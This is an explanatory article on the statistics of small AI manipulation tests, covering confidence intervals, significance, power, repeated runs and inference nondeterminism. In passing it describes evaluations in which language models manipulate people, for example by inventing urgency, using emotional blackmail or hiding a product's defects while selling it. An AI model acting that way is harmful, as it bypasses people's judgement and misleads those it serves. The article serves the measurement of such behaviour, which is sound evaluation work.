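# Telling a real change in AI manipulation from chance when the test is small

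## What small manipulation tests measure and why their scores move by chance

Most AI researchers use "manipulation" to mean influencing people by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it, for example by inventing a deadline, playing on guilt, or leaving out a fact that would change their mind. Manipulation tests put a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) in situations where it could do this. Evaluators then count how often it does, or measure how far it succeeds. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and academic groups run them to compare companies' models. People eventually ask whether a new model manipulates more than the old one.

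Tests of AI manipulation often use only a hundred or so prompts, or a few hundred people. Scores from tests that small change from one run to the next even when the model hasn't changed. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a safety document from the developer xAI, gives a typical example. In MakeMeSay, a game in which the tested model must trick another model into saying a codeword without using the word itself, Grok 4 won 0.13 of its games and the newer Grok 4.20 won 0.08. The card gives neither the number of games nor a margin of error. If each model played 100 games, two equally skilled models would show a gap at least that wide about one time in four. If each played 2,000, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Omitting margins of error is the norm in the field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on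 AI benchmarks (standardised test sets), of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Prompts, simulated users and real people

The cheapest test is a fixed set of prompts, called items. Evaluators write situations in which manipulation would help the model, send each one to the model and grade the response. Several items may be different wordings of the same situation, which is called a scenario, and each response to an item is a run. Another language model, the judge model, usually does the grading. The manipulation rate is the share of graded responses counted as manipulative. Some tests don't use a judge model. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave the tested model a product to sell, sometimes one with known defects. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program checked each answer against the product's true specification.

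Manipulation often takes more than one message, so other tests have a second language model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios in which a user brings a dilemma, such as one about a purchase or a career, to a model that has a private instruction about its objective. Each of 13 models held one four-turn conversation per scenario. A judge model then scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. A thousand scenarios is a lot for this field, but with only one conversation per scenario, a model's result on any single scenario depends partly on chance.

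Only an experiment with people can show whether manipulation works on them. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk with different models, or with none, and compare what the participants believe or do afterwards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 233 participants, who faced financial decisions such as purchases and emotional ones such as how to handle a conflict.

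Prompt sets and simulated dialogues are chiefly propensity tests: they measure how often a model tries to manipulate. An efficacy test is an experiment on how far people's beliefs or actions change after dealing with a model. A rise in propensity is poor evidence of a rise in efficacy. In the public-policy experiments that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran at Google DeepMind, telling the model outright to use manipulative techniques raised the share of responses containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, and the two groups of participants still did not differ significantly in what they believed or did. (MakeMeSay fits neither label well. It scores success, but success against a machine.)

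### An invented case

Suppose a developer has a propensity test of 120 items, made of 30 scenarios in four wordings each. It puts every item once to its older model and once to its newer one, and the same judge model grades all 240 responses. The older model manipulates in 18 items, a rate of 15%. The newer one manipulates in 27, or 22.5%. Since both models faced the same items, the developer can also sort the items by what each model did:

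| | Newer model manipulates | Newer model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model manipulates | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Older model does not | 16 | 86 | 102 |
| Total | 27 | 93 | 120 |

On these items, on that day, manipulation rose by 7.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. The developer needs to know whether the newer model would also manipulate more on other items of the same sort, with fresh responses. That depends on how much of the gap is due to chance, which can affect the scores in several ways.

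### Where chance gets in

A test score depends partly on which scenarios the developer happened to write. The developer could have written 30 others that were just as good, and some of them would have tempted the newer model less. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes a test's questions as a draw from an unseen "question universe". The score on those questions only estimates the average over the whole universe, which is the quantity of interest. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no other source of noise. Model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. This still isn't reliable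 evidence that B is better, because chance in which questions are drawn typically moves such a count by about 5.

Switching to a different type of item can change a score far more than drawing new items of the same type. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by manipulation rate in each of five tasks, under instructions that permitted manipulation. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, each comparison is very rough, but an average so close to zero across ten of them makes a general ranking of manipulativeness unlikely. So the developer's 22.5% is a rate for this kind of scenario, and even a perfect measurement of it would be little help in predicting the rate in another kind.

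Scores also vary between runs, because a model may respond differently to the same item and receive a different grade. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this for a related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, using 876 prompts, four fairly small models and 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how much randomness the model uses). Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one grade across the 20 tries. That figure overstates how often two tries disagree, because 20 tries give the grade more chances to change. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but not completely over 120 items.

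The judge model adds error that testing more items does not remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate the same 141 responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the judges' disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, margins of error calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% too small compared with corrected margins that allow for what other judges might have decided. A developer interested only in one judge's opinion could use narrower margins than the corrected ones, but few readers of a manipulation score care about one particular judge's opinion.

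When a developer uses the same judge to grade both models, as it does here, the judge's general strictness doesn't affect the comparison, but its biases still do. Arawjo notes that judge models are known to favor long or confident responses, for instance, so a newer model's score could rise or fall just because it writes longer responses.

An efficacy test samples people instead of test items. Some people are stubborn, some are suggestible, and some agreed with the model before talking to it. When an experiment randomly divides a couple of hundred people into groups, one group may well end up with more suggestible people.

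Evaluators most easily forget the chance variation that comes from the version of the model. Training involves random choices, and Wang counts the training seed, the training settings and the number of training steps as further sources of noise. A developer that trained the "same" model again would get a slightly different one, with a slightly different manipulation rate. Evaluators may not even be testing the version that the public gets. xAI reports results for its final version unless it states otherwise, but it gave outside evaluators an early one. According to its card, the rate at which successive models went along with a user's delusions was 0.04 for Grok 4, 0.08 for Grok 4.1 and 0.02 for Grok 4.20. The rate may really have risen and then fallen, or the differences may be partly chance variation between versions. With only one version per generation, nobody can tell which.

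### How far luck can move a score

Toss a fair coin 100 times and the number of heads will seldom be exactly 50. It will typically miss by about 5, which is 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this typical miss the standard error: the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless data would give. For a rate *p* measured on *n* unrelated items,

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

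The standard error for the coin is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. For the older model it is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120) = 0.033, or 3.3 points, and for the newer one it is 3.8 points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

With one run per item, this figure takes in the luck of the items and the luck of the run together. It includes nothing for the judge or the model version. It also assumes unrelated items, and the developer's come in fours, so the true standard errors are probably larger. (Anthropic found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on some popular tests.)

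A simple 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 9% to 21% for the older model and 15% to 30% for the newer. If evaluators built such ranges in study after study, about 95 in 100 would contain the true value, though any one range either contains it or does not. This formula is unreliable at this sample size, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it below a few hundred data points.

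The two ranges overlap, but ranges can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the models is clear. Finding out whether anything has changed requires testing the difference directly.

A significance test assumes that nothing has changed and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. That frequency is the p-value. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads, or 40 or fewer, in 5.7% of sets of 100 tosses. It gives 61 or more, or 39 or fewer, in 3.5%. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, so 61 heads would count as evidence that the coin is unfair and 60 would not. Since one extra head can change the verdict, the exact cutoff deserves little weight.

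Suppose the two models had the same true rate, about 19%, and each answered a separate set of 120 unrelated items. A gap of at least 7.5 points in either direction would appear in about 14% of such comparisons, so the rise is not significant on this rough test. This test doesn't account for both models answering the same items, which usually makes a comparison more precise, or for the items coming in groups of four, which usually makes it less precise. A proper analysis has to account for both.

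Small tests are most misleading when readers take "not significant" to mean "no rise". A test can raise a false alarm, which is a significant result when nothing has changed, and the 5% threshold limits this to about one in twenty such comparisons. A test can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the true manipulation rates are 15% for the older model and 22.5% for the newer one, so the newer model manipulates 50% more often. The rough test on 120 items would give a significant result only about a third of the time. The other two thirds of the time, even a careful developer would report no significant change despite the real rise.

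The one-third of developers that detect the true 7.5-point rise will all overestimate it, because an observed gap must be at least about 10 points to be significant at the 5% level on this test.

### What each mistake costs

Chance movements in these scores matter because developers may act on them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, counts harmful manipulation among those risks. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may soon be capable enough to contribute to severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan, which in most cases centres on extra safeguards. The framework concerns what a model is able to do, so a propensity score like the developer's 22.5%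 would be at most part of the evidence, but an alert based on such a score would work the same way.

A false alarm triggers that process needlessly. Staff and outside experts spend time on a harmless model, its release may slip, and users may face restrictions that protect nobody. If the review finds the model still far from the critical level, the framework lets Google move the threshold. That is sensible after a sound alert, but repeated false alarms would give evaluators reason to trust the test less and raise the threshold.

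The alert is supposed to come early enough to leave a safety buffer before the next full assessment, and a missed rise uses up that buffer without anyone noticing. The developer will also use the 22.5% model as the baseline for its next model, and another rise of the same size may again fall short of significance. After several such rises, the manipulation rate could double or triple without any report showing a significant change.

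Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, meaning a 20% risk of missing the change they are looking for. They thus treat a false alarm as the worse mistake, which is reasonable for journals that want to keep out spurious discoveries but much less clearly right for a warning test. If an alert leads only to a larger retest, a false alarm requires a few hundred more responses and perhaps a day's work, so a developer could well accept a false-alarm risk above 5% to miss fewer real rises.

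## Put an uncertainty interval around one model's manipulation rate

The 95% interval taught in most introductory textbooks, called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It gave roughly 9% to 21% for the older model and 15% to 30% for the newer one. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results varies from study to study roughly in a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

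This reasoning is less reliable for small tests, for two reasons. A count of rare events doesn't follow a bell curve, because it can't drop below zero but can easily be double the expected number. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, because the true rate is unknown. So if a test happens to catch too few manipulative responses, both the estimated rate and the margin of error will be too small.

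### Where the usual interval fails

The problem with the usual interval is easiest to see at low rates. xAI scored Grok 4.20 at 0.02 for going along with a user's delusions. If that score came from two bad conversations in 100, the usual interval would run from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a rate can't be negative. With 100 conversations, the lower end falls below zero whenever one to three of them are bad.

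The result is worse if the test finds no manipulation. The observed rate and the standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, and fifty clean responses would seem to prove that the model never manipulates. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

The usual interval also fails in cases that look safe. Its coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated this exactly in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% when the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% when the true rate is 10.7%.

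More data can even make the coverage worse. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. About 15% of tests of this size find exactly one case. The interval for one case extends just past 0.5% with 591 trials but stops just short of it with 592, so all of those tests then miss the true rate.

Textbooks usually add a rule of thumb, such as using the formula only if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found such rules unreliable. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet coverage is 91.9%. Even in arbitrarily large samples, coverage can be 92.6% or lower in cases that meet the stricter version of the rule.

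### How far short it falls in small AI tests

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, sizes that specialised AI tests often have. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for each rate, and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse in smaller tests.

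A shortfall of 2.5 points means that the interval misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That shortfall is an average over all possible rates. The formula works best at middling rates and worst at low ones, and manipulation rates are often low.

They recommend replacing the usual formula with either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, and they give no sample size at which the usual formula becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so nobody needs to decide how large is large enough.

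The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage by generating the true rates exactly as the method assumes, with every rate equally likely. When the rates were generated in other ways, including one that clustered them around 17%, close to the older model's 15%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests. That is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the tests grew.

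### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate rather than the observed one. If the true rate were 9.7%, for example, the standard error for 120 items would be 2.7 percentage points, and the older model's observed rate of 15% would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors away. The lower end of the interval is therefore 9.7%.

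Solving for both ends gives a formula, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96:

centre = ( *p* + *z*² / 2*n* ) / ( 1 + *z*² / *n* )

margin = *z* × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*² ) / ( 1 + *z*² / *n* )

For 120 items, *z*²/*n* is 0.032 and *z*²/(2*n*) is 0.016. The older model's centre is (0.15 + 0.016) / 1.032 = 0.161, and its margin is 1.96 × 0.0336 / 1.032 = 0.064, so its interval runs from 9.7% to 22.5%. The newer model's centre is 0.234 and its margin is 0.074, so its interval runs from 15.9% to 30.8%.

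The formula puts both centres slightly closer to 50% than the observed rates, as if the test had included about four extra responses, half of them manipulative. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut based on this. It adds two manipulative and two clean responses to the data, then applies the usual formula. For the older model, that gives 20 out of 124 and an interval of 9.7% to 22.6%. Brown and colleagues recommend this version for samples above 40 because it is the simplest, and the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for smaller ones.

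### Jeffreys and exact intervals

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each true rate is before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior counts for very little: it has the same weight as one imaginary response, half manipulative and half clean. After *x* manipulative responses in *n*, the plausibility of each rate follows a curve called a beta distribution, with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½. The interval is the middle 95% of that curve. For the older model the parameters are 18.5 and 102.5, and the interval is 9.5% to 22.2%. Finding its ends takes software, since there is no simple formula. (The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend works the same way, but its prior counts as two imaginary responses, one of each kind.)

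Bayesians call the result a credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. Most readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell curve. It contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at any rate and sample size, but the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

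Arawjo compared these methods while building evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. He simulated small tests, mostly of 15 to 100 items, at 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulations per combination. The table gives each method's average and worst coverage in those simulations, along with its results for the two models and for a test with no manipulation in 50 responses.

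| 95% interval | Older model (18 of 120) | Newer model (27 of 120) | None in 50 | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 8.6% to 21.4% | 15.0% to 30.0% | 0% to 0% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 9.7% to 22.5% | 15.9% to 30.8% | 0% to 7.1% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 9.5% to 22.2% | 15.7% to 30.6% | 0% to 4.9% | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 9.1% to 22.7% | 15.4% to 31.0% | 0% to 7.1% | 97.6% | 95.0% |

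The usual interval's average coverage rose from 69.1% with 15 items to 91.3% with 100. Its worst result was 16.6%. Coverage can be very low when a test is small and manipulation is rare. For example, if the true rate is 2% and a test has 15 items, about three tests in four will catch nothing and produce a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Arawjo repeated the comparison on random subsets of large real benchmarks, taking the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The gap was smaller, with average coverage of 90.6% for the usual interval and 95.8% for Wilson.

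Bootstrap intervals did no better than the usual formula. A bootstrap redraws the observed results at random thousands of times and measures how much the average moves. If the test found no manipulation, every redraw also contains none, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the usual formula. In the simulations, the bootstrap's average coverage was 82.5%, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

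He made Wilson the default for rates in evalstats. Jeffreys scored almost the same, and he chose Wilson mainly because he preferred a non-Bayesian method. For the two models here, switching between Wilson, Jeffreys and exact moves either end of an interval by at most 0.6 points, and the usual formula is only about a point off. The method matters much more when a test catches few or no cases. All four methods treat the 120 items as independent, so the developer's real uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests.

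### When a test finds no manipulation

Suppose a model gives 50 independent responses, each to an unrelated item, and none is manipulative. The useful question is how high the true rate could be. If it is *r*, the chance of 50 clean responses in a row is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 50 times. At a true rate of 3%, that chance is about 22%, so a clean test would be no surprise. At 5.8% it falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so 5.8% is the upper bound with 95% confidence. In general:

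upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper end. The Wilson and exact intervals in the table reach 7.1% because they allow only 2.5% there. A one-sided bound makes sense when the only question is how high the rate could be, but the developer should label it so that nobody compares it with the upper end of an ordinary interval. The Jeffreys interval stops at 4.9% because its prior gives extra weight to rates close to zero. That may be a fair assumption for some models, but it's a poor basis for a safety claim. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of both the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals dips when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%, so the exact bound is the safest choice here.

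By the rule of three, if none of *n* responses is manipulative, the 95% upper bound on the manipulation rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives 6% for 50 responses and 2.5% for 120. To support a claim that a model manipulates less than 1% of the time, a test needs about 300 responses with no manipulation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, for medical trials, that a formula with an adjustable confidence level is more flexible than the rule of three. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above gives the 99% bound, which is 8.8% for 50 responses.

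A single manipulative response changes the bound considerably. One case in 50 raises it from 5.8% to 9.1%.

These bounds also assume that the judge model would have caught every manipulative response. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study found no harm. If the judge catches only 80% of manipulative responses, the 5.8% bound applies only to the manipulation it would catch, and the bound on all manipulation is 5.8% divided by 0.8, or about 7.3%.

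### Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal

The Wilson intervals for the two models overlap between 15.9% and 22.5%, but this overlap doesn't show that the models don't differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* includes this inference in a list of misreadings of confidence intervals, which it credits to Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

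Two manipulation rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Two estimates from separate samples rarely miss by a lot in opposite directions at once, so the standard error of their difference is smaller than the sum of their standard errors. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and a gap of 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8 points, is significant. The two intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2 × 1.96, or about 3.9 points, so any gap between 2.8 and 3.9 points is significant despite the overlap.

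Suppose the newer model had manipulated in 31 of the 120 items instead of 27. Its Wilson interval would run from 18.8% to 34.3% and still overlap the older model's, but the rough test for two separate sets of unrelated items would give a p-value of about 4%.

Two 95% intervals that don't overlap do imply a p-value below 5%, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to interpreting household health surveys, explains. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.6%, so checking for overlap is much stricter than a 5% test. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to reproducing a 5% test. That can help someone who has only a chart, but a developer with the data should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

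### Bars of one standard error

Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies plot error bars at all, the bars almost always extend one standard error either way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval. Many of these bars are not clearly labeled. Arawjo found one chart on which Anthropic noted that the bars came from bootstrap sampling, but not whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The only chart he found with 95% intervals was from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

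Error bars of one standard error would make the developer's result look much stronger than it is. The older model's bar would run from 11.7% to 18.3% and the newer model's from 18.7% to 26.3%. Because the bars don't touch, a reader would probably conclude that manipulation has clearly risen. But by the rough test, a gap at least this wide would appear about 14% of the time if nothing had changed. When two such bars just touch, the p-value is about 16%.

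## Run each prompt several times and measure how much the answers vary

With one response per item, evaluators can estimate how uncertain a score is but not where the uncertainty comes from. The developer's older model manipulated in 18 of 120 items. It might manipulate every time on those 18 items and never on the rest, or it might have a 15% chance of manipulating on each of the 120. A single run can't distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. Evaluators can average out luck in the responses by running the same items again, which takes only computing time. To reduce luck in the choice of items, they have to write more items.

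### Why the same item gets different responses

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. That token joins the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again for the next position. One unusual draw can therefore change everything after it. A sales reply that opens with "Honestly" might admit a defect that a reply opening with "Great choice" leaves out.

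The temperature setting controls how strongly random sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same item always gets the same response.

Evaluators can also fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. This makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result still depends on one set of draws, which may be lucky or unlucky. Wang calls the method brittle because it works only on the exact same model, so it can't make a comparison between an older and a newer model fair.

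### Responses vary even at temperature zero

In practice, temperature zero does not make responses identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

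The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still matters. The engineers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference this small can change which one ranks first.

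A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an evaluator who sends the same prompt at a quiet moment and a busy one may get two different responses from an unchanged model. Thinking Machines found that when a model generates text, the order doesn't depend on which of the chip's cores finishes first, although that is a common explanation. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests computes exactly the same results.

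The engineers then rewrote the core calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The repeatable software was slower in a separate trial with a smaller model, where the first version took 55 seconds to write 1,000 short responses and an improved version took 42, compared with 26 for the standard software. The engineers had not yet put much effort into making it faster. An evaluator with their own machines could accept the delay, but one who tests a model through a company's public service can't control how the servers do arithmetic.

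A model's answers can also change with the system it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed the responses, most of all in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. If a developer tested its older model last year on one system and its newer model today on another, the systems could account for part of the gap. Running both models again on the same system rules out that explanation.

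These effects persist at ordinary temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities directly in four models small enough to run on one GPU. Changes in the batch moved a token's probability significantly when it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was close to 0 or 1. Server load therefore matters most where the model's next token is uncertain.

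### Item variance and run variance

Each item has its own true rate, which is the share of endless runs in which the model would manipulate. Item variance measures how much these rates differ from item to item. Run variance measures how much the result on a single item varies between runs. For an item with true rate *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), and evaluators average this over the items. The law of total variance states that the two add up:

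total variance = item variance + run variance

Repeating each item *K* times divides only the run variance by *K*. For *n* unrelated items,

standard error = √( ( item variance + run variance / *K* ) / *n* )

The older model's total variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. If it always manipulates on 18 items and never on the others, all the variance is item variance, and the standard error stays at 3.3 points however often the developer repeats the test. If it has a 15% chance of manipulating on every item, all the variance is run variance, and ten runs per item cut the standard error to 1.0 point. A user who sent a randomly chosen item five times would have a 15% chance of meeting manipulation at least once in the first case and a 56% chance in the second.

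Most real models fall somewhere in between. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates a case in which every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally common across items. Compared with a single run, two runs per item cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs by half and six by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences between the items.

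### How many runs the developer needs

The developer cares about the difference between its two models on the same items. From the 23 items on which their grades differed, that difference has a total variance of 0.186 per item. A single run can't show how the total divides, so assume an item variance of 0.060 and a run variance of 0.126. (Item variance now means that the true gap between the models is wider on some items than on others.)

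With one run per prompt, the standard error of the difference is √(0.186 / 120), or 3.9 points. With ten, it is √((0.060 + 0.0126) / 120), or 2.5 points. Even with unlimited runs, it would be √(0.060 / 120), or 2.2 points.

| Runs per item | Responses from both models | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 3.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 480 | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
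| 3 | 720 | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 1,200 | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 2,400 | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| No limit | – | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

These figures ignore clustering, so the true standard errors are probably larger, and so is the floor.

The first few runs help most. Five runs per item give three-quarters of the possible improvement, and doubling to ten adds only about another eighth. Miller's rule is to stop when the run variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the item variance. In this example, that quotient is still 42% of the item variance after five runs and 21% after ten.

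New items would improve precision more than repeated runs. If the developer spent the same 2,400 responses on 1,200 different items, with one run each, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points. But somebody would have to write and check 1,080 more items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for balancing the two costs:

best number of runs = √( ( run variance / item variance ) × ( cost of a new item / cost of one more run ) )

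Here the first ratio is 0.126 / 0.060, or 2.1. If a new item costs as much as ten more runs on both models, the best number of runs per item is between four and five. If it costs as much as 50, the best number is ten. The exact choice matters little, because precision changes slowly around the best value.

### Do not count repeated runs as new items

Ten runs of 120 items produce 1,200 pairs of grades, but the pairs aren't independent, because ten runs of one item give little new information about other items. If an item happens to make the newer model unusually likely to manipulate, all ten runs will reflect that. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.186 / 1,200), or 1.2 points, about half the correct 2.5. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would then do so about 32% of the time.

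Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this mistake. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and used an automatic judge to check whether each program worked. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice the right width for the average score on those 99 problems alone. Pooling the runs mixes variance between problems with variance between repeated runs, so the intervals are wrong for both purposes.

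The opposite mistake is to repeat the whole test several times and report how much the total score moved. Every repeat uses the same prompts, so this spread contains only run variance. If the developer did this ten times, it would calculate a standard error of 1.0 point for the average gap, which would be right if it cared only about those 120 prompts. Wang accepts this approach for a fixed list, such as a driving test with published questions, but few manipulation tests are like that, because users will send other prompts.

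The correct method is to average the grades for each item first, then calculate the standard error from the 120 item averages, or from the 120 differences when comparing two models. This automatically includes both kinds of variance.

To decide whether more runs are worthwhile, evaluators also need to estimate the two parts separately, which takes at least two runs per item. They can estimate one model's run variance from the disagreement between runs of the same item, by averaging *K* / (*K* − 1) × *r*(1 − *r*) over all items, where *K* is the number of runs per item and *r* is the share of that item's runs graded manipulative. For a difference between two models, the run variance is the sum of the two models' run variances.

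The item variance is harder to estimate, because chance variation between runs also makes item averages differ. With two runs per item, the developer's item differences would have a variance of about 0.123, double the assumed item variance of 0.060. Subtracting the run variance divided by *K* removes the excess. Wang tested this correction on 500 mathematics problems with five runs each. Without it, estimates of the variances were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the item variance is probably close to zero or the pilot is too small to measure it.

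Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per item. This pilot works only if the runs are separate. Some services store responses and return the stored copy when they receive the same prompt again, which would make the run variance look like zero, so evaluators should turn this storage off. It also makes sense to alternate between the two models and spread the runs over different times of day, so that a busy server doesn't affect only one model.

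### How large run variance is in practice

The most detailed measurements come from coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, systems that let a model read files, run programs and edit code until it has finished a task. They gave the agents 500 software-repair tasks, using three models, each with two versions of the surrounding software and two temperature settings. They ran every combination ten times, or 60,000 attempts in total. Within a single combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, so a developer that ran its agent once could have reported a score anywhere between the two.

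Every run used the same tasks, so these gaps include no variance from the choice of items. Scores on a 120-item test with the same run variance per item would vary about twice as much between runs, because √(500 / 120) is about 2.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on mathematics and coding, and measured prediction noise (the run variance), data noise (the item variance) and their total. When two models were compared on the same questions, run variance was usually larger than item variance. On the 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. In such cases, averaging several runs can make a comparison much more precise. On a code-reasoning test, item variance was larger at temperature 0.2, but run variance was larger at 0.8.

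Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

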